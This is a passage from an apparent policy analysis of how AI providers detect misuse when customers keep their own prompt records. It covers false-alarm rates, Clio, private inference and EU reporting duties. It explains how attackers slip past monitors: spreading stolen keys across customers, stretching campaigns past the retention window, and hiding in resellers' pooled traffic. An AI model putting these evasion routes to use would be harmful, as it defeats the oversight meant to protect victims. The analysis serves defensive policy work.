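Anthropic argues for leaving review to customers' own staff because they are cleared to see confidential material, but that clearance doesn't make them able to judge misuse. The insurer's analyst can establish that the claims software never sent a request, but she is much less likely to know whether a series of questions about growing bacteria amounts to work on a weapon. Specialists at Anthropic might know, but they can't read the questions.

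Expertise isn't always enough either. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had access to the content of the ExploitGym run and still decided that nobody needed to stop it.

Some customers won't review their alerts at all. Help Net Security tells security chiefs that staffing the alert queue is now their job, and the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS that zero retention moves the forensic burden without removing it. Anthropic says alerts fit into a security team's existing software. Abdullahi, who advises replying within seven days, doesn't report what Anthropic does about a customer that never replies. Suspending customers who don't reply would mostly punish honest firms that are short of staff, but waiting indefinitely would let customers ignore alerts without consequence.

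The problem is probably small at first. The companies that helped design the system include a quarter of the Fortune 100, and firms of that size have people who answer alerts at night. But Anthropic wants to make the system broadly available, and smaller customers are less likely to have staff who do this.

### One operation in several stores

An attacker who uses keys stolen from five companies leaves records in five separate stores. In the earlier illustration, ten mildly suspicious requests from each of five unlinked accounts left the odds for each account at about 1.4 in 10,000, far too low to trigger an alert. The provider can compare alerts from different customers' records, but this attack would produce none.

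OpenAI gives attackers who coordinate across accounts as one reason for its system, and Anthropic says that detection has to connect activity "across time and accounts". Neither says whether those accounts can belong to different customers. A customer with twenty accounts could put all their records in one store, and a scan could connect them without breaking any promise. To connect a hospital's records with a bank's, the scanner would have to take some data out of each store, even if only a numerical fingerprint of each suspicious exchange. The monitoring metadata Anthropic receives might include such fingerprints, but the company hasn't said so.

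The cloud platforms divide the evidence further. AWS and Google run some of the safeguards themselves, so no single company scans all the Claude traffic. Provider-held logs were already partly divided in this way, since AWS does not share the content it retains on Bedrock with the makers of the models. Customer-held records also divide the evidence within each platform.

Anthropic has already seen an attacker of this kind, the French-speaking activist who rotated keys stolen from several of its customers. The customers could have caught him only if at least one of them had noticed traffic on its key that was not its own. The others would not have found out unless Anthropic or that customer had worked out that he was using other customers' keys too.

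### Resellers and their users

A company that sells an AI product to others has the opposite problem, because one store mixes many people's traffic. If a software vendor offers a contract-drafting assistant to 2,000 law firms, the scanner may see one account with tens of thousands of users. This would dilute a malicious user's score, and it could also lead the scanner to raise a false alarm by combining different users' questions.

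Both providers' remedy is an identifier for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* shows how a developer can attach one to a request. Anthropic suggests that customers assign IDs to their users and store them with each call, so that they can find the offending content later. Customers can also choose to pass the IDs to Anthropic, which recommends hashing them first, replacing each with a code that stays the same for the same user but doesn't reveal who the user is.

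Hashed IDs fit well with customer-held records, because the provider can give the vendor the ID linked to an alert and the vendor can look up the person. But they work only as well as the vendor's checks on who signs up, and a person who uses two vendors' products will normally have two unrelated IDs.

The vendor may not be allowed to investigate either. Its law-firm clients can object to the vendor's staff reading their files for the same reasons that the vendor objects to Anthropic reading them. Cognition, which sells AI programming agents, says in Anthropic's announcement that with the new system "customer data and identities never leave our side". Cognition will therefore have to do any investigation that depends on knowing who the user is.

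A vendor also has a commercial reason to be lenient with a user who pays well. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, so the vendor risks its own access if it ignores abuse. If OpenAI revoked that access over one user, though, it would also cut off the 2,000 law firms.

### Campaigns longer than a month

Some operations last longer than the records are kept. With the earlier invented figures, an account reaches even odds of being malicious after 44 suspicious requests. If the requests arrive once a day and the scanner has access to only the latest 30 days, it never has more than 30 of them, and the odds never rise above about 1 in 38, however long the operation lasts. The actual window could be shorter.

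A scanner that kept a running score after the text expired would reach even odds on the 44th day, but the requests from the first two weeks would be gone by then.

The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies, so the required 30 days may only be a minimum. A bank that kept its records for a year would have better material for an investigation than Anthropic's own 30-day log provided, but the older records would help detection only if Anthropic also scanned them.

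AWS's documentation promises ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until 31 December 2026 to customers eligible for Anthropic's program. Until then, an eligible Bedrock customer who relies on that promise has no monitoring across requests.

### A thousand false alarms

Even a customer that answers every alert will mostly be answering false ones, because attacks are so rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider's customers run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are malicious. The detector catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, and misses one attack. Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly.

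| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 9 | 47% |

The detector has to become about a hundred times more precise, without missing more attacks, before roughly half its alerts are real.

A provider with its own logs could have reviewers read all 1,009 transcripts. At 15 minutes each, one person would need a little over six weeks. A provider that sees only each alert's category and severity, such as "cyberattack, high", depends on what customers report. Suppose that six of the true alerts come from stolen keys at honest customers, who confirm them, and three come from a customer that is itself the attacker and denies them. The provider receives six confirmations and 1,003 denials, and can't tell which three denials are lies.

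Counting alerts for each customer doesn't reliably identify misuse. If 1,000 customers each run 1,000 sessions, and one session in 1,000 triggers a false alert, about 80 customers will have three or more false alerts by chance. In practice, false alerts would also cluster at security firms and biology laboratories, whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

A second, more careful model could read the flagged records before anyone receives an alert, without a person seeing them. If it kept 90% of the true alerts and cleared 99% of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alerts would remain. This is the most promising way to reduce false alarms, and neither design rules it out. It works less well for authorised security tests, because a test and an attack can contain identical requests, and the contract that makes the test legal is usually not in the records.

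### Learning from cases nobody can read

Anthropic used to rely on human reviews to audit its automated systems and decide edge cases, according to *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older policy page. Its September announcement still describes human review of flags as useful for confirming misuse and clearing false positives. Under the new system, the reviewer works for the customer, and the provider receives the reviewer's verdict but not the reasons for it.

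Customers' verdicts on alerts help the provider only up to a point. If customers reject 95% of the alerts in one category, the provider can raise that category's threshold, but the detector will then miss more attacks. To reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, the provider would need to know what the false alarms have in common, perhaps a phrase in a popular coding tool. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't use the customers' data to train models or classifiers, so it can't train the detector on these cases either. Attacks that the detector misses also remain undiscovered, because nobody reviews the sessions it let through.

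Suspending an account is hard to defend on this evidence. The Indian Express observed in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives beyond the right to appeal. In an appeal, an honest law firm may have to show OpenAI the client documents that it chose ZDR to protect. A dishonest customer can submit only the harmless half of the exchange. OpenAI could use its index to check whether anything was missing, but if the customer refused to send the rest, or sued, OpenAI could offer only a label produced by its own software, while the customer would hold the underlying text.

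### What outsiders have checked

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* found in early September that independent audits were missing. Reports on the two launches don't mention any such audits, or any independent test of how many attacks the systems catch.

Anthropic's announcement includes many customer endorsements, but they mostly concern custody of the data. Wells Fargo, for example, is pleased that its logs stay in an environment it manages, under its own keys, while Anthropic operates the detection. A bank can verify much of this by inspecting its storage and the log of requests to use its keys, but it can't see what the scanner does with the text after decrypting it, or how often the scanner misses an attack.

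These gaps call for different tests, because confirming that the provider receives little data would not show how well the monitoring detects attacks. An auditor could check what the provider receives by inspecting the scanner's code and the data that leaves it. Measuring detection would require staged attacks in consenting customers' accounts, some of them spread over several customers and several months.

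### The comparison with bank archives

Regulators in other sectors have long relied on records that the supervised company keeps. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), securities dealers, including the trading arms of large banks, must keep their business communications for at least three years. Their own staff review the messages for signs of misconduct. The banks already work this way, which may be why they found Anthropic's design acceptable.

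The SEC can demand copies, however, which the AI provider can't do. A trader who wants to hide a message knows that an official may one day read it, and the archive still exists if a complaint arrives years later. The SEC can also punish a firm for failing to keep records. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan's securities business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for not preserving business messages that employees had sent on personal devices. An AI company's main sanction is to stop serving the customer, which costs it revenue.

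The recipient of a trader's message may have kept a copy, but the only recipient of a prompt is the provider, which has promised to delete it.

The AI systems are stricter than a bank's archive in one respect. Anthropic's system writes the records itself and its software searches them without asking the customer what to look for, whereas a bank's archive covers only the channels the bank records, and the bank decides what to search for. A closer parallel is the tachograph, the sealed device in a lorry that records driving hours. EU law makes the haulage company keep the records for at least a year, although the company would gain from hiding a tired driver. Inspectors can stop the lorry and read the device at the roadside, but nobody outside an AI customer's company can open its records without its consent or a legal order.

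## What can reveal an incident when the provider sees no content?

A provider that can't open a customer's records still knows when, how much and from where the customer uses its model. It can also study the traffic of customers without ZDR, and people who saw the damage may report it.

### Data about use

To bill a customer, the provider has to count requests and measure their size. It also sees each request's arrival time, key and network address, which gives a rough location. These data are well suited to detecting stolen keys, because a thief seldom uses a key the way the owner's software does.

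The choice of measurement makes a large difference. In the ten-day example, the thief added 100 requests a day to the insurer's 10,000. Suppose the insurer's daily total has a standard deviation of about 500. An alarm set at three standard deviations needs 1,500 extra requests in a day, far more than the thief adds. Adding up the excess over many days helps only slowly, because the random variation grows too. After n days the thief has added 100n requests, while the standard deviation of the total is 500√n. The excess would reach three standard deviations after 225 days, long after the ten-day theft had ended.

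Other measurements would expose the thief on the first day. The insurer's requests are about a megabyte each, mostly scanned pages, while his are a few lines of text. If the claims software runs only at night, a hundred daytime requests stand out. They also come from a network address the insurer has never used. A provider can do better by letting the insurer restrict its key to its own network addresses, which makes the key useless to most thieves.

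This works because claims software behaves so predictably. A software company whose 500 programmers run coding agents at all hours, from home and from hotels, has no steady pattern from which a thief's activity would depart.

| Data | If a thief uses the key | If the account's owner is the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Weak, unless the thief sends a lot | Shows fast, sustained automation, which honest batch work shares |
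| Timing and size | Strong for regular software, weak for varied use | Says little |
| Network address | Strong, until the thief works from a machine near the owner's | Can link accounts that share an address |
| Calls to tools the provider runs, such as web search | Strong if the owner's software never uses them | Shows that an agent searched or ran code, but not why |
| Payment and identity checks | No help, because the thief never goes through them | Shows who is responsible and can link accounts |

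The provider can count the tool calls it runs itself. When the customer's own software runs a tool, the tool's name and instructions are part of the exchange, so ZDR normally covers them.

The provider can't distinguish research from attack using any of these data. A tester with permission to break into a network and a criminal without it may send the same number of requests at the same pace and use the same tools. In the earlier odds calculation, a feature that is equally common in both groups multiplies the odds by 1, however often the provider observes it. Identity checks help a little more because they add outside information. A registered security firm with named staff is more likely to have permission than an anonymous account, but the check doesn't establish that the firm has permission to test a particular target.

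There is some evidence that usage data can reveal incidents, but it consists of individual cases. Anthropic used the pace and volume of requests to judge how much of GTG-1002's work Claude had done. Heavy traffic from several accounts also led it to people reselling access to Claude. In both cases Anthropic could then read the content, so neither shows what usage data alone would have revealed. A provider could test this by running a detector on only the usage data from past cases where reading the content had already established whether an incident had occurred.

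### Patterns across many conversations

Aggregate analysis uses models to find patterns in a large body of conversations, so that people don't have to read them. The best-documented system is Anthropic's, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described in these steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation in a sample and summarises what the user wanted in one or two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details.
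2. Software converts the summaries into embeddings and groups those with similar meanings.
3. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads some of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

Analysts see the titles, descriptions and counts. The method is cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations by the 2024 estimate.

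Clio is fairly accurate at describing what many people do. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, it recovered the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the models' reluctance to deal with such subjects, which also made the test data worse. People who checked 200 real conversations against their summaries found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests.

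Anthropic uses a different version of Clio for safety work. This version skips the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace its results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* distinguishes the two versions. The promise that employees never see customer-specific data applies only to the research version.

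The safety version found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts turned out to be an automated network, and Anthropic removed them.

#### Why one serious incident disappears

If one person asks for help with a dangerous pathogen in five conversations from a single account, the research version of the software either puts those conversations in a group of their own, which it discards as too small, or adds them to a larger group about ordinary biology.

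Dropping the minimum size doesn't solve the problem. If the five conversations join 995 harmless ones, the model that writes the title reads a random 50 of the group's summaries, and there is about a 23% chance that these include any of the five. Even then, the title has to describe what the 50 have in common, so it will probably be about microbiology homework. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". They also keep the number of groups secret, since an attacker could use it to estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

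Anthropic ran the safety version of Clio on some API traffic but excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. Those customers benefit only indirectly, when Anthropic fixes classifier errors found with Clio in other traffic. By comparing Clio's groups with the classifiers' flags, Anthropic found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material and wrongly flagged security-related programming questions, the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests for help with CVs. But a fault that appears only in hospital or bank traffic won't show up in consumers' conversations.

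#### The system in 2026

Anthropic has renamed the research version Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The studies excluded data from Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the pilot covered even less business use than the 2024 safety runs. When the tool finds violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team.

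Those results are leads at best. Anthropic says that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that the descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems. A model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one each time, however trivial. The prompts also slightly favour titles that describe harm clearly. A provider that acted on such a title alone could easily ban harmless people.

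Privacy improvements will make rare incidents even harder to find. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published results. They couldn't, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, are less reassured, because they extracted medical details about invented patients from a local copy of Clio.

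They would prefer a formal guarantee, which at least one comparable system offers. The usual kind is differential privacy. In its simplest form, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the designer chooses. By Bayes' rule, reading the results can raise someone's odds that a particular conversation took place by at most the same factor. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so odds of 1 in 100,000 could rise to at most 2.7 in 100,000. This protects an honest patient's conversation very well, but also protects a single attacker's conversation to the same degree.

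A provider might still include ZDR customers by summarising each conversation as it arrives and deleting the text. In Anthropic's tests, about 10% of raw conversations contained private information, and about 1.5% of the summaries still did. Private information disappeared from the sample only after the summaries were grouped and summarised again. The provider would therefore have to store some confidential material before reaching a harmless result, unless the whole process ran somewhere it couldn't see the data.

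### Private inference

Private inference is an attempt to build such a place, by hiding prompts from the provider even while the model processes them.

It relies on processors that can set aside a sealed area and encrypt its memory. The machine's owner can start or stop the program inside but can't read its data. Before the insurer sends a claim, its software requests an attestation from the processor, a signed statement that contains a fingerprint of the exact program in the sealed area. If the fingerprint matches a program the insurer trusts, the software encrypts the claim so that only this program can open it. The model reads the claim inside the sealed area, writes its summary and encrypts that too. The model works on readable text, so when Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts stay encrypted while the system processes them, that is true only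 for anyone outside the sealed area.

A classifier can therefore run in the same place. It could read the prompt and the answer, block a dangerous request and send out only a category and a severity. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these techniques can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Attestation could also make the safeguards easier to verify. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and nobody noticed. If the fingerprint had covered the filter and its settings, an automatic comparison could have detected the change on the first day.

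The signal that leaves the sealed area must carry little information about the request. A signal limited to 20 categories and five levels of severity has 100 possible values, so it carries fewer than seven bits. An alert that included a sentence written by a model could reveal a patient's name.

Tetali also lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. Updates are a problem because the fingerprint changes when the provider retrains its classifier against a new jailbreak. Customers must then either approve each version or accept whatever the provider signs. The first option leaves some of them with an outdated classifier, and the second requires the trust that attestation was supposed to replace. Publishing the classifier would let customers inspect it, but attackers could practise against their own copy. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the code that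 controls what leaves the sealed area and keep the classifier secret.

Incidents are harder to handle in sealed hardware, because even the usual exceptions to ZDR need special arrangements. A provider could keep a suspected CSAM image for review, as OpenAI now does, only if the sealed program released it. To detect incidents across requests, the program would have to store encrypted records between them, as Private Safety Processing does. OpenAI presents sealed hardware and Private Safety Processing as parts of one package called Private Intelligence, but it hasn't explained whether the later review of stored records will also take place in sealed hardware.

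The protection isn't absolute either. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users still have to trust the hardware maker, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself. Security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from sealed areas, in some cases by attaching equipment to the computer's memory. The data centre operator, whom the seal is meant to keep out, is in the best position to do that.

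On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers had begun testing the company's version. OpenAI says it combines this kind of hardware with strict, verifiable controls. The company had not disclosed the technical design, the test customers, the price or a launch date, according to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Google, Meta and Apple already run similar systems, and Apple uses its own for Siri requests sent to the cloud.

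OpenAI may extend sealed processing beyond business customers. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes a team that wants to keep users' data private "even from OpenAI" across ChatGPT, the API and future consumer devices. If sealed processing reached the consumer version of ChatGPT, OpenAI would no longer see content from people it has never vetted, or the ordinary conversations from which it could otherwise learn what its classifiers miss. It would still have usage data and any signal its classifier sends out.

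### Victims and public traces

A victim that notices an attack, as Hugging Face did, knows what the attacker did to its systems, which the provider may never learn from its own data. But the victim usually can't tell which model was involved, because its logs show the attacker's computers and not the company that provides the model.

One exception is an agent that works through tools the provider runs. When a model fetches a web page or runs code in the provider's containers, the connection comes from the provider's network addresses. A victim who sees those addresses in its logs knows to contact the provider. If the provider logs outgoing connections, it can match the time of the connection to an account without seeing any prompts.

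Searching public code can reveal leaked keys before anyone misuses them. GitHub, the largest host of public code, searches it for API keys and alerts the companies that issued them. If the insurer's contractor had published the key there, the provider might have cancelled it before the thief's first request. This is probably the cheapest protection against leaked keys, and it doesn't affect confidentiality. It can't detect keys that criminals steal in a break-in and don't publish.

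Some malware also calls a model while it runs, so it has to carry an API key and often its prompts. A researcher who finds a copy can send both to the provider, which can use the key to identify and close the account and the prompts to see what the malware was using the model to do. The provider then sees content from a ZDR account without breaking its promise to the customer.

Malware that a model wrote in advance has no such label. The provider could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each program its model writes for a ZDR customer and delete the program itself. If a victim later found the same file, its fingerprint would match the stored one. But an attacker could prevent an exact match by changing a single character. Looser fingerprints would still match after small edits, but they reveal more about the text. Customers could also fairly object that any fingerprint is still a record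 of their output.

### Warnings from other laboratories

AI companies can also share findings with each other, such as the network addresses, email addresses and payment details of a banned group, or a description of a new jailbreak. Under ZDR, a provider can still immediately check the account details against its own customers and train its classifiers on the jailbreak.

The best evidence that such warnings work is that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its test runs. Anthropic could do so only because it had stored them.

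The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, has an agreement for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. The agreement's usefulness depends on how quickly companies admit to problems that may embarrass them and how much they can disclose about customers. A company that holds no content will also have less information to share.

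### Clauses that oblige the customer to tell

When a customer keeps the only copy of its prompts, the most direct solution is a contract that requires it to report incidents. Existing rules are weaker. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, customers "may share" content with the company after an alert, so sharing is voluntary. Anthropic expects customers to reply to each alert, but that doesn't cover attacks that trigger no alert.

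Under European data-protection law, the AI provider, as the customer's processor, must tell the customer about a breach of personal data. The AI Act requires business users to report incidents to providers, but only if they use high-risk systems. Under Article 26, users who have "identified a serious incident" must immediately inform the system's provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider here is the company that made the system, so a hospital might have to tell the vendor of its prescription software but not the laboratory whose model the software uses. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

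The word "identified" leaves the most important decision, whether to investigate, to the customer, and a hospital that never investigates its errors won't identify any incidents. Contract clauses that begin "if the customer becomes aware" have the same weakness. Another common wording requires the customer to report any serious incident "caused by" the model. After the wrong dose in the earlier example, the hospital could honestly decide that the model wasn't the cause and not report it, even though the provider needs the report to find the cause.

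A stricter clause would require the hospital to report any death or serious injury in which staff had used the model's output, whatever the suspected cause. It would set a deadline in days, because a hospital told to report "promptly" could delay while its lawyers discussed liability. The hospital would have to preserve its log of the exchange, but it could withhold patients' notes and send only the time, the type of harm and the request ID. With these details, the provider could look up the model version and any classifier scores, and could warn other hospitals if it received several similar reports.

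Even a strict reporting clause is hard to enforce, because a provider that sees no content can't tell when a customer hasn't reported an incident. It would normally find out from a victim, a journalist or a court case, perhaps years later. Customers also have reasons not to report, since a report may become evidence against them in a lawsuit or lead to them losing access to the model.

Among the published cases from 2025 and 2026 where it is known who first reported the incident, none came to light through a notification clause. This is only weak evidence that the clauses fail, because providers have little reason to publicise a customer's confidential report, and some of the incidents happened in tests that involved no customer.

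## Can a provider that agrees not to look still meet its EU duties?

As of December 2026, neither a court, the Commission nor the AI Office is known to have ruled on whether a provider can offer ZDR on a systemic-risk model and still comply with Article 55. The question affects every major seller of ZDR, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have all signed the Code.

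The Code can be read as allowing ZDR, as prohibiting it, or as making its permissibility depend on how dangerous the model is and what else the provider does to catch misuse. This last, risk-based reading fits the text best, though during 2026 it became less favourable to plain ZDR on the most capable models.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a method for choosing between them. It covers a different part of the Code, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, but it applies the usual tools of EU legal interpretation. Lawyers look at the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text, then the purpose. They also consider proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have a practical effect.

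### The permissive reading

Zero data retention is arguably compatible with a provider's EU duties, because the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5 are only examples. A signatory could run per-request classifiers, collect user reports and watch public forums without storing prompts. Signatories also report incidents only "to the best of their knowledge", and recital (d) preserves confidentiality.

The phrase about knowledge is weaker support than it looks, because it limits what a report must contain rather than how hard a signatory must try to find out. Recital (d) doesn't clearly protect a ZDR promise that goes beyond what EU law requires.

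*Effet utile* is also a problem for this reading. If a contract could remove the need for monitoring, a provider could give ZDR to all its customers and still comply. Measure 3.5 would then have little practical effect on the misuse that is hardest to detect.

### The strict reading

The argument that such a provider cannot meet its EU duties rests on the purpose of the rules. Monitoring must be "appropriate", signatories must interpret their commitments in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, and recital (j) calls for documenting information before an incident happens. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm act legal, reads this as a call for proactive, continuous tracking.

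Near misses strengthen the argument. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Hennis points out that the term appears repeatedly in the Code but not in the AI Act. A provider with ZDR can count the attacks its classifier blocked, but if an attack got past the classifier and failed only because the target had good defences, the transcript may be the only evidence of the near miss.

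The surrounding text suggests that the drafters did not intend a general duty to store prompts, which they would probably have stated explicitly. They set retention periods of five years for incident files and ten for technical documentation, but none for customers' prompts. They require at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation, but no similar samples from customers' traffic. The appendix also lists risks to privacy and personal data among the examples that signatories must draw on when they identify systemic risks.

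### The risk-based reading

Under recital (c), scrutiny should be proportionate to the systemic risk. A provider can therefore offer plain ZDR if it can show that the remaining risk is acceptable without looking across requests. The three cases in the table are hypothetical, and the last column is a judgement of how strong the provider's argument would be.

| Use under plain ZDR | What the provider could argue | Strength |
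|---|---|---|
| An older model, weaker than models anyone can download | An attacker gains nothing by using this one | Strong |
| The most capable model, in hospital software that sends only prescriptions in a fixed format from fixed addresses | The format and the address check leave a thief little room | Moderate |
| The most capable model, in coding agents with internet access at a large software company | Per-request checks catch enough | Weak |

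The Code already applies the first row's reasoning in its security commitment, which exempts a model if a more capable one is publicly available for download.

Vetting helps the provider's argument, since the Code lists limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. But vetting doesn't stop people from using stolen keys, and signatories must allow a safety margin for the possibility that someone circumvents safeguards.

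The difficulty with this reading is that signatories mostly judge themselves. They must describe the limitations of their safeguards in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the final Code gave less detail on risk frameworks than earlier drafts and relied more on general principles, and suggested that the Commission may be hoping that a market consensus will emerge.

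### Have the 2026 systems raised the standard?

Under the Code, best practice is the method that providers of systemic-risk models accept as best at a given time. The state of the art goes beyond that, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. Appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, so a method can become the standard before most companies use it.

Providers have no agreed best practice for confidential traffic. Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google handling storage and safety checks in different ways. Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are good candidates for the state of the art, because both can connect requests without showing the content to the provider's staff. But no independent party has published a measurement of how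 many attacks they catch. In the harder simulation by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the gain was about ten percentage points, which a provider could call useful but not necessary.

Anthropic and OpenAI may find their own statements harder to get around than the definition. Both have called retention essential and built systems that look across requests, so neither can easily tell the AI Office that checking requests one at a time is enough for its strongest models.

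Until August 2026, a provider could also argue that the only alternative to ZDR was to hold its customers' secrets. Customer-held records make that argument much weaker. They also weaken the case for provider-held logs, because under EU proportionality law a measure is not necessary if a less intrusive one works equally well. However, customer-held records may not work equally well, since they don't let trained reviewers confirm an alert as provider-held logs do.

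Anthropic's interim waiver of its 30-day rule is an awkward case because the Code lists safeguards becoming "materially less effective" as a reason to reassess a safety framework. Anthropic could reply that the waiver covered only approved customers. That argument is reasonable under the risk-based reading, but it depends on how well Anthropic vetted those customers.

### When does the reporting clock start?

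A provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. When customers hold the records, that moment is hard to identify, because the provider gets an alert first and may not learn what happened until much later.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a thief uses the insurer's API key to break into a freight company and copy its staff records. The theft of personal data makes the event more likely to meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition prevails over any competing interpretation of the Code.

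| Date | Event | What the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March (day 1) | The thief breaks in | Times and volume of requests |
| 3 March (day 3) | The monitoring system raises an alert | "Cyberattack, high" |
| 8 March (day 8) | **Report due if the alert started the clock** | The same, unless it has asked the insurer |
| 12 March (day 12) | The insurer confirms the theft and names the freight company | The harm, the victim and the model's role |
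| 17 March (day 17) | **Report due if the confirmation started the clock** | The same |
| 31 March (day 31) | The insurer's records of the break-in may expire | The same |
| 5 or 14 April | First update due, if the case is still open | Whatever the insurer has shared |

The case for 8 March is that the Code covers breaches that a signatory only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" its model caused. The first report can be incomplete, and filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. A provider that suspended the insurer's account on 3 March because of the alert would struggle to explain why the same alert gave it no reasonable suspicion.

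The case for 17 March is that an alert suggests an attempt but doesn't show a breach. Most alerts are also false. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, only 9 of the most precise detector's 19 alerts were real. If one real attack in five succeeds, only about 9% of that detector's alerts would reflect an actual breach, and about 0.2% of the least precise detector's would. If providers reported every alert, the AI Office would receive mostly false alarms, so whether an alert is enough depends on the detector's precision, which only the provider can estimate.

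European data-protection law suggests a position in between. A company must report a breach of personal data within 72 hours, which the EU's data-protection authorities count from when the company is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. They allow a short investigation first, but expect the company to begin it promptly and to have processes for detecting breaches. On that approach, the provider could spend a few days questioning the insurer but could not wait until 12 March. The Code's threshold of reasonable suspicion is lower than reasonable certainty, which favours starting the reporting period earlier.

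For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) sets an outer limit of 15 days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The reporting period can therefore start before the provider knows. If the Code had the same wording, and the insurer's analyst had understood the alert on 8 March but its lawyers had taken until 12 March to reply, the report would be due on 13 March, leaving the provider one day to write it.

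The European Commission hasn't applied that wording to general-purpose models, and its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) concerns high-risk systems. In a summary of the high-risk rules, the law firm Freshfields says the provider's duties pass to the deployer if the deployer can't reach the provider, for example because it gets no answer within 24 hours. No comparable rule applies when a customer doesn't answer a model provider.

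The records from 1 March may also expire before the first update is due. The Code's five-year retention rule doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the signatory, which never had the records.

Under plain ZDR, there might be no alert. If every request passed the per-request classifier and the freight company saw only the thief's computers, the provider would never become aware of its model's involvement. No deadline would start to run, so the provider would not have missed one.

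### The incentive not to know

Once a provider discovers an incident, it has to report it, investigate the cause and perhaps revise its argument that the model is safe enough to sell. If it doesn't discover the incident, it avoids all of this until a victim or journalist finds out.

Providers also have some freedom to decide what counts as a reportable incident. Hennis writes that they have every commercial reason to read the threshold narrowly, though in the example he discusses, the agents' use of the German wiki, OpenAI reported an incident that may have fallen below it. In another case, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely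 clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

Outsiders can't check whether a report was late. *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, a story by the Spanish news agency EFE published by Swissinfo, dates the agents' activity on the wiki from 11 May to 2 July. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had OpenAI's report but declined to say when it arrived.

There is also evidence that companies sometimes choose to look for problems. Anthropic searched its stored test runs without a regulator's order and published what it found. OpenAI's new system gives it more warnings about ZDR customers than it had before, so there are more occasions when a reporting deadline could start. But OpenAI also decides how much detail each signal contains. A signal limited to "policy violation, medium" would rarely be enough to create a reasonable suspicion, so the design of the signal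 partly determines when the law requires a report.

Courts outside the EU have refused to excuse deliberate ignorance. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated this wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. Under the court's test, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

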